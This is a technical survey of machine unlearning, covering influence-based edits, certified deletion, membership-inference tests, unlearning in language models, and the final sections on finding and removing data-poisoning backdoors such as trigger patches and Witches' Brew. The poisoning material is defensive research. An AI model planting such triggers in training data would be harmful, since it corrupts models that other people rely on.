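Guo and colleagues' step requires inverting the Hessian, which takes about d³ operations for a model with d parameters. In *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020) note that for linear regression, updating a stored inverse takes about kd² operations for k deletions, and the plain influence edit takes about d². Their method, the projective residual update, takes about k²d operations. With 3,000 parameters and one deletion, it was more than 3,000 times as fast as retraining and about nine times as fast as the influence edit.

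The update first uses the leverage correction to compute the retrained model's predictions for the deleted inputs without retraining. It then makes the smallest parameter change that produces those predictions. In the line fit, the retrained model would predict 4 at x = 4, and only θ = 1 gives that prediction, so the update is exact. With thousands of parameters, the predictions for k deleted inputs determine the change in only k directions, and the update doesn't change the parameters in any other direction.

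Izzo and colleagues measured how much of the distance to the retrained model remained after each edit, using synthetic data with 1,500 features:

| Forget set | Influence edit | Projective residual update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ordinary examples | 38% | 92% |
| 100 ordinary examples | 14% | 88% |
| 5 examples scaled up 100 times | 99% | 92% |
| 100 examples scaled up 100 times | 99% | 88% |

The influence edit is clearly better than the projective update for ordinary examples but almost useless for extreme ones. Izzo and colleagues prove that the change it makes approaches zero as the size of the deleted example grows. If the wrong point in the line fit were (40, 0), the edit would raise θ from 0.0019 to 0.0037, while retraining would still give 1. The size of the example doesn't affect the projective update, but in these tests that update never covered more than 12% of the distance.

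The projective update does better than the influence edit on a test designed around privacy. Izzo and colleagues gave only the examples to be deleted an extra feature that perfectly predicted their label. A model retrained without those examples would give this feature a weight of zero. On their sparsest synthetic data, with 100 deletions, the projective update removed the weight completely, while the influence edit left 98% of it. On 2,100 Yelp reviews, the influence edit came closer to the retrained parameters overall, but it failed to remove the extra feature's weight for larger groups of deletions. Neither edit comes with a certificate.

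### How many deletions a model can take

Even perfect deletion can make a model worse. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of estimating the average of coin flips, scored 0 or 1, under squared loss. Subtracting the deleted flips from the stored average matches retraining exactly. But suppose there are 500 zeros and 500 ones, and everyone who asks for deletion has a 1. After 167 requests the average has fallen to 0.4, which adds 0.01 to the expected loss on new flips.

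They define deletion capacity as the largest number of examples a method can delete under a given (ε, δ) guarantee while keeping this added loss within 0.01, even if the examples are chosen to do the most harm. For convex losses, their Newton-type method can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) examples, compared with n/d^(1/2) for methods that rely on differential privacy alone. With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, that is 100,000 deletions compared with 10,000. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, established the exact limit for methods that rely on differential privacy alone. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) achieves a capacity that doesn't shrink as the number of parameters grows, provided the deleted examples resemble the rest.

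Sekhari and colleagues' method adds no noise to the original training, unlike Guo and colleagues' method. For deletion, it uses stored summary statistics instead of the training data. In general, some information beyond the model has to be stored. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. In the line fit, for example, replacing the three correct points with (3, 0.75), (3, 0.75) and (2, 0.75) also gives θ̂ = 0.158, but deleting (4, 0) should then give 0.273 instead of 1. The right answer can't be worked out from θ̂ and the deleted point alone, but here it would be enough to store one more number, the total curvature.

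Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, relax the requirements. They protect only against an attacker who can see what the system has stored, because they consider it unrealistic to guard against one who knows all the retained data. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, keep the original standard but need less noise. Differential privacy sets the noise by the largest change possible across all datasets, whereas a deletion certificate compares two models that share the same retained set, so the noise only has to cover changes possible given those data.

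### Certificates for deep networks

The Newton step relies on mostly the same conditions as influence functions, and deep networks rarely meet them. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* that the step gives only a local result for a network, which assumes that retraining would end in the same valley of the loss. A certificate also requires known limits on how fast the gradient and Hessian can change, and nobody can calculate useful limits for a large network.

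Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, drop the convexity requirement by making two changes. They keep the parameter vector no longer than a constant C during training, and they add damping λ larger than the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. The distance between the edited and retrained models is then at most

2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min),

where M limits how fast the Hessian changes and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue. They add noise in proportion to this limit. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with C = 20, they compared a version of the limit that allows for unfinished training with the actual distance:

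| Damping λ | Guaranteed limit | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 26.17 |

The edit seems to have achieved very little. Two parameter vectors of length at most 20 can't be more than 40 apart, so leaving the model alone would have given a better guarantee than any in the table. Whenever λ_min is zero or negative, as it usually is in a deep network, the formula can't give a limit below 2C. With λ at 10,000 the step is close to zero, so 26.17 is roughly the distance of the unedited model, and the larger steps brought it no closer.

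The certificate is very weak. Zhang and colleagues set M by hand and took λ_min to be zero, which they acknowledge makes the certified level imprecise. They report values of ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100, the definition lets one outcome be 10⁴³ times as likely under editing as under retraining. Editing was more than ten times as fast as retraining and hardly affected test accuracy, but on the 1,000 deleted images the edited network scored 87.8%, compared with 88.0% for the original and 82.7% for a retrained network.

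Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, obtain a meaningful certificate, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, by giving up the Newton step. Their main method has three stages:

1. Shorten the parameter vector to a fixed maximum length.
2. Train on the retained set for a number of steps, limiting the length of each gradient and adding random noise to the parameters every time.
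3. Once the noise is enough for the certificate, continue with ordinary training on the retained set.

The proof compares the model with a hypothetical second model that never trained on the forget set and goes through the same stages. The shortening limits how far apart the two can start, and the repeated noise then makes them hard to tell apart. The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss. The last stage can't weaken the guarantee, because it never uses the forget set.

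The noise nearly destroys the model. In one run on CIFAR-10, the network had about 20,000 parameters and the maximum length was 20. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per parameter has a typical length of 35, and the method added it 30 times. Accuracy collapsed, then recovered within about one pass over the data and overtook that of a network trained from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information survived. But with the settings they report, each step also halved the parameters, so 30 steps would shrink the original values to less than a billionth of their size. The noisy parameters may simply have been a better starting point than the usual random ones.

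Koloskova and colleagues' method needed modestly fewer passes than retraining. After deleting a tenth of the data, it reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% in 23 passes, compared with 30. With a frozen ResNet-18 and a small trainable network on top, it reached 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes instead of 34. They expect the method to become harder to use as the number of parameters grows.

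More recent work tries to reduce the damage from noise. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) modifies Koloskova and colleagues' method to add noise to one block of parameters at a time, while the certificate still covers the whole model. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) fits the amount of noise to the example being deleted, so typical examples need less. When training itself is noisy, the paper's full certificate covers only ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). Extending the approach to deep networks remains an open problem.

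## Unlearning in deep networks

Most unlearning methods for deep networks have no certificate, so researchers have to judge them by testing the edited model. Researchers can use influence scores to compute a parameter update, guide fine-tuning, or choose which training examples to forget.

### Accuracy on the forget set

Low accuracy on the forget set is the wrong measure of unlearning when the deleted examples were chosen at random. A model retrained without some photos of dogs still recognises most of those photos, just as it recognises other dogs it has never seen. Wu and colleagues prove that after a random deletion, the retrained model's expected accuracy on the forget set equals its expected accuracy on new data.

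They deleted a random 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images from a ResNet-18 and compared several methods with exact retraining. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column is a membership score, which should be close to the retrained model's value:

| Method | Forget set | Retained set | Test set | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.75 | 100.00 | 94.35 | 12.62 |
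| Further training on the retained set | 99.74 | 99.84 | 93.82 | 2.53 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 20.02 | 20.35 | 20.39 | 36.96 |
| SalUn, which changes only the parameters most sensitive to the forget set | 99.10 | 99.93 | 94.16 | 8.19 |

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set step by step. It gives by far the lowest accuracy on that set, but only because it ruins the whole classifier.

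How well a model should perform on the forget set after unlearning depends on what the set contains. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that a model retrained without an entire class should fail on that class. If the forget set contains only examples that the original model misclassified, nobody can predict how a retrained model would perform on them. Only retraining without the forget set gives the right target in every case.

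### Membership inference

Membership inference is a test of whether an example was in a model's training set. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that it was if the model's loss on the example is below a threshold, because models usually fit their training examples more closely than new ones.

Suppose an attacker uses a threshold of 0.1 on equal numbers of deleted and new examples:

| Model | Deleted examples below 0.1 | New examples below 0.1 | Attacker's accuracy |
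|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| Retrained | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| After too much gradient ascent | 5% | 60% | 77.5% |

The retrained model holds no information about the deleted examples, so the attacker can only guess. In the last row, the attacker reverses the rule and treats a high loss as a sign that an example was deleted. Pushing the loss too high made the deleted examples easier to identify than before.

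An average can also hide a few deleted examples that the attacker can easily identify. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore report the share of deleted examples that the attacker correctly identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. With perfect unlearning, this share would also be 1%.

Some examples are naturally easy and have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Stronger tests account for this by using hundreds of trained models to estimate what to expect for each example. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) compares the distribution of an example's margin over many unlearned models with its distribution over many retrained ones. Its measure, KLoM, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical. For two normal distributions of equal width, KLoM is half the squared distance between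 their means, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 and a shift of two gives 2. A classifier that guesses at random would pass a test that only compares deleted examples with new ones, but it would do badly on KLoM.

Passing any of these tests is weaker evidence of unlearning than a certificate. Wu and colleagues advise against telling users that such a score proves a model has erased their data.

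### Editing the parameters

The most direct way to unlearn with influence functions is to take the Newton step from the previous section, with damping and without a guarantee. Gradient ascent also moves the parameters along the forget set's gradient, but it omits the inverse Hessian, so it does not account for which directions matter to the retained data. Warnecke and colleagues (2023) applied such influence updates to a model's parameters. Golatkar and colleagues (2020) instead added noise, mostly to the parameters that matter more to the forget set than to the retained set.

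Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, tested an improved version of the influence edit as one of their baselines, using a ResNet-18. When they deleted one CIFAR-10 class, the edit lowered accuracy on that class from 99.7% to 7.6%, while test accuracy on the other classes fell from 94.4% to 90.2%. (The paper's text describes a drop of about 15%, which does not match its table.) The edit did much more damage when they deleted one of several similar classes in CIFAR-100, such as boys from the people group. Averaged over 20 such groups, accuracy on the retained images fell from almost 100% to 69.3%.

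When the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the edit lowered accuracy on it only from 99.5% to 99.1%, whereas retraining without it gave 94.3%. A small edit should have the best chance of working in this case, because the retrained model differs least from the original.

### Weighting gradient ascent by influence

Fan and colleagues' own method uses influence only to decide how hard to push on each example. They designed it for a company that no longer has the retained data, which rules out both retraining and further training on that data. It works as follows:

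1. Freeze every layer except the last.
2. For each example in the forget set, compute its influence score for the loss on the whole forget set. The curvature also comes from the forget set alone, and in practice only from the diagonal.
3. Ignore examples with negative scores, take the square root of the others and divide by their sum.
4. Run gradient ascent on the forget set for a few passes, using these numbers as weights.

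With scores of 9, 4, 1 and −2, the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The examples that most support the model's fit to the forget set are weighted most heavily. The square root keeps a few extreme scores from dominating the weights.

Fan and colleagues compared different weights for deleting one CIFAR-10 class. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Weights | Forget set | Retained set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
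| Equal | 0.48 | 75.89 | 72.43 |
| By size of gradient | 0.93 | 91.66 | 83.16 |
| By loss | 0.02 | 94.43 | 87.34 |
| By influence | 0.02 | 98.62 | 92.89 |

Influence was the best choice of weights, but freezing layers seems to matter at least as much. When Fan and colleagues kept the influence weights but updated every layer, test accuracy fell to 61.6%, lower than for gradient ascent with equal weights. The equal-weight figures are identical to those of the paper's general gradient ascent baseline, so that test may not have frozen the same layers as the others.

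Deleting a whole class by changing only the last layer is easy, because the change only has to lower the output for that class. The 5% of the forget set with the highest influence was enough to bring accuracy on the class to zero. But the frozen layers still contain whatever they learned from the deleted images, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might exploit this.

The results for random deletions are weak, and so is their evaluation. The paper's tables mark lower accuracy on the forget set as better, even where retraining leaves that accuracy high. On CIFAR-10, the method left forget-set accuracy at 98.6%, far from the 94.3% that retraining gave. On CIFAR-100, it lowered forget-set accuracy from 97.7% to 93.6%, whereas retraining gave 75.7%. Accuracy on the retained set also fell by 2.3 points, so more than half of the drop was probably general damage to the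 model.

A further test deleted a random half of CIFAR-10, or 25,000 images. The retrained model used as the reference scored 73.0% on the forget set and 80.6% on the test set. The two scores should be nearly equal when the deletion is random, so something was probably wrong with the reference.

### Language models

Fan and colleagues also tried their method on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The model had to forget a twentieth of the authors. The main rivals were NPO and SimNPO, which treat the answers to be forgotten as ones the model should avoid. The results were:

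| Method | General usefulness (higher is better) | Probability of the forgotten answers | PrivLeak | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 48 | 6 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.06 | 80 | 18 |
| SimNPO | 0.35 | 0.17 | −12 | 15 |
| Influence weights | 0.33 | 0.09 | −83 | 17 |

Influence weighting is a reasonable compromise on the first two measures. The model also stayed fluent. When the prompt was about the jobs of one author's parents, who were a banker and a research scientist, its output was that they worked for the government, whereas the model trained with NPO repeated the word "indeed".

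The PrivLeak results suggest the opposite. PrivLeak compares membership inference on the unlearned model with the same test on a retrained model, so the ideal value is zero. The paper marks lower values as better, so −83 appears to be the best result in the table, although it is the farthest from zero.

A smaller experiment has a similar problem. Fan and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on artificial sequences and made it forget two of the patterns. They measured how far its predictions on those patterns were from a retrained model's and counted a larger distance as better, but a larger distance is worse if the goal is to match retraining. These experiments are some evidence that influence weights can suppress particular answers in a language model without badly damaging it, but they are not evidence that the resulting model resembles one that never saw the data.

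### Changing the training images

Another way to guide fine-tuning is to alter the training images, so that ordinary training on them moves the parameters as a deletion would. Song and colleagues (2023) had developed a method of this kind, deep perturbation learning, to make classifiers more accurate. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues tested whether it could delete data:

1. Multiply the forget set's average gradient by the damped inverse Hessian.
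2. For each of 5,000 candidate images, work out which small pixel changes would bring the image's own gradient closer to producing the desired move.
3. Make those changes and fine-tune the model briefly.

Before running the final comparisons, they traced the public code and found two errors that had hidden what the experiments were testing. The code computed the pixel changes on randomly cropped, mirrored and rescaled copies of the images, then applied them to the originals, so a change meant for a dog's ear could end up on the grass. The code was also supposed to adjust the labels, but the adjustments were so small that they were lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, and the labels never changed. Any effect in the experiments meant to alter only labels must therefore have come from the accompanying fine-tuning.

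Wu and colleagues corrected the first error and tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and three random seeds, deleting a random tenth of the training images each time. The method failed at direct deletion with all three seeds. Even the most favourable version from the first seed, which they picked after seeing the results, classified 100% of the forget set correctly and had a membership score of 0.48, compared with 94.6% and 12.38 for retraining. A setting that preserved the model's accuracy lowered accuracy on the forget set by only 0.098 percentage points more than on the retained set, or one image in 1,024.

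They also added the method to another unlearning method to protect accuracy on the retained data, and this met their criteria with one seed out of three. When they used it as a starting point for a method that unlearns with adversarial images, no seed met the criteria, and computing the pixel changes added 47 to 63 seconds.

The study tested only random deletion, so the method might still work for deleting a class or a set of unusual examples. The approximation of the inverse Hessian was also poor. After 20 steps of conjugate gradients, 98.5% of the original error in the equation remained, and after 80 steps, 98.0% remained. The image changes computed from the two solutions had a cosine similarity of only 0.22. The experiments therefore rule out the direction this code produces, but an accurate influence direction might do better.

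A check on a second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, was inconclusive for direct deletion because the public code had another fault. The model was trained on rescaled images but evaluated on unscaled ones, which cut its accuracy from 57.6% to 12.3%. Correcting this changed the results more than switching unlearning methods did.

### Fine-tuning towards predicted outputs

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In the four-point line fit, the loss on the deleted point (4, 0) should rise from 0.199 to 8, its value under a line fitted without the point. Gradient ascent keeps raising the loss past 8, since a steeper line always fits the point worse. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Each deleted example has its own correct loss, which nobody knows without retraining, and the examples reach their correct losses at different times.

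Their method, datamodel matching, uses data attribution to estimate the targets:

1. For every example in the forget set and a sample of the retained set, predict the output of a retrained model by taking away the deleted examples' estimated contributions.
2. Fine-tune the existing model until its outputs match the predictions.

In the line fit, the correct target at x = 4 is an output of 4. Fine-tuning towards that target moves θ to 1, where the output matches the target, and then stops. But the method depends entirely on accurate predictions. The plain influence formula predicts θ = 0.291 after the deletion, which gives a target of 1.16, so fine-tuning would stop much too early. With the leverage correction, the target is exactly 4.

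Georgiev and colleagues use linear datamodels, which give each training example a coefficient for each output. One way to find the coefficients is to train many models on random subsets of the data, then regress the output on which examples were present. This takes far more computation than retraining once, although a developer can reuse the coefficients for later deletion requests. Methods related to influence functions can estimate the coefficients with less computation.

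On CIFAR-10 and Living-17, a set of animal classes from ImageNet, datamodel matching came closer to retraining than existing methods did with the same amount of computation. Fine-tuning on the predicted outputs worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on a retrained model's actual outputs. The evaluation is much stronger than most in this area. It compares distributions over many models for each example, covers the forget, retained and validation sets, and reports the 95th percentile as well as the average, which could hide a few bad failures. However, the experiments only cover image classifiers.

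### Finding poisoned examples

Sometimes nobody knows which examples the model should forget. In a poisoning attack, someone plants altered examples in the training data to make the model make mistakes. For example, the attacker might add a small patch to some pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limit signs, so that the trained model misclassifies any stop sign with the patch. The developer may discover the attack only when the model makes such a mistake.

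The obvious approach is to compute influence scores for the mistaken prediction and remove the training examples at the top of the list. According to Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, this often misses poisoned examples and removes many clean ones. Their method looks at how the scores change when the query changes:

1. Take one test image that the attack has affected, and score every training image with EK-FAC for its influence on the model's prediction.
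2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test image, give it a random label, and compute the scores again.
3. Subtract the old scores from the new ones. The scores of poisoned images should fall sharply, because the altered query no longer matches the attack.
4. Repeat with other alterations, and flag the training images whose scores fall below a threshold nearly every time.
5. Remove the flagged images and retrain.

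A single alteration also lowers the scores of some clean images. The fourth step helps because few clean images have scores that fall a lot under almost every alteration.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on a ResNet-18. One adds a visible patch, and another spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew makes imperceptible changes and leaves the labels correct, so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. The poisoned images made up between 0.25% and 1% of the training data. The table gives the precision and recall for finding them:

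| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall | Δ-Influence precision | Δ-Influence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
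| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |

Retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. The next best methods, including plain EK-FAC, did so in three. Most of the images Δ-Influence flagged were clean, however. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, it flagged roughly 3,800 images to catch 500 poisoned ones, while EK-FAC flagged about 17,000, a third of the training set.

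The low recall for Witches' Brew did not matter. On CIFAR-10, removing the 19.4% of poisoned images that the method found stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 80.6% left it fully effective, so the attack depended on only a small share of the planted images. This is good evidence that the scores can identify causes, although each Witches' Brew attack has a single target image, so the percentages are based on very few outcomes.

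The results also depend on the choice of query. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image, the method found only 8.4% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Using several affected test images helps, even with plain EK-FAC. On a dataset of larger images with a patch attack, EK-FAC's precision rose from 22% to 49% when they used ten queries instead of one and kept only the training images that scored highly for nearly all ten. Test accuracy after retraining rose from 68.7% to 77.8%, close to Δ-Influence's 79.9%.

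A user would also have to set the threshold without knowing which examples are poisoned. Li and colleagues tuned it on validation data to best balance finding poison against raising false alarms, which seems to require some examples already known to be poisoned.

### Removing poison without retraining

After poisoned examples are found, their effect on the model still has to be removed, and retraining may take too long. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods using the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation of the original training. The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters fine-tuned on film reviews. None consistently removed the effect of the poisoned examples as well as retraining did.

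One of their attacks is harmless and exists only to test unlearning. It adds random noise to some training images and records it. A model trained on those images depends slightly on the noise, so the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels of the clean image tends to point in a similar direction to the noise. The inner product of the gradient and the recorded noise, suitably scaled, averages zero for a model that was not trained on the noisy images and more than zero for one that was. The test needs one training run instead of hundreds.

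The standard membership test, an attack based on the loss, catches so few training examples at a 1% false-alarm rate that almost every unlearning method appears to succeed. The noise test showed that none of the methods fully removed the deleted images. Earlier claims of successful unlearning that rely only on the loss-based test are therefore weak.

Success also depended on the attack. In one attack, 1,250 poisoned images lowered the classifier's test accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% achieved by retraining. Gradient ascent reduced it to 10%, no better than guessing. But further training usually failed against attacks on particular test images. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on the same kind of network, also found that results varied with the attack and its size. One method preserved test accuracy when removing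 2,500 images with flipped labels but not when removing 5,000.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on linear models. Poisoned examples move the parameters much farther than the same number of clean examples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in directions that the clean data hardly affect. Suppose the poisoned images contain a bright pixel that is black in every clean image. In a linear model, the clean images give that pixel's weight a gradient of zero, so further training on them will not undo the poison's effect on it unless there is a penalty on large weights.

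An influence edit is in principle better suited to this, because it uses the gradients of the poisoned examples and the inverse Hessian enlarges the update in directions of low curvature. None of the eight methods in the study was an influence edit, so the study doesn't show whether one would work in practice.

Li and colleagues were more successful with further training. After Δ-Influence had flagged the suspect images, continuing to train on the rest removed the poison about as well as retraining, and it worked well even though many of the flagged images were clean. Differences in computation or in the exact attacks may explain why these results conflict with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Two methods that act directly on the flagged images, by gradient ascent or by shrinking the weights most important to them, removed the poison but greatly reduced accuracy, because they also unlearned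 the clean images.

Even full retraining fails if too much of the poison remains in the data. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Goel and colleagues (2024) in which retraining without a random half of the poisoned images did not remove a simple patch attack. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the new model learns the same trigger again from the poison nobody has found, so exact retraining is no longer the right standard of comparison. Its method instead weakens the parameters that matter most to the known poison, with protection against outliers among those parameters. Unlearning this way lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.
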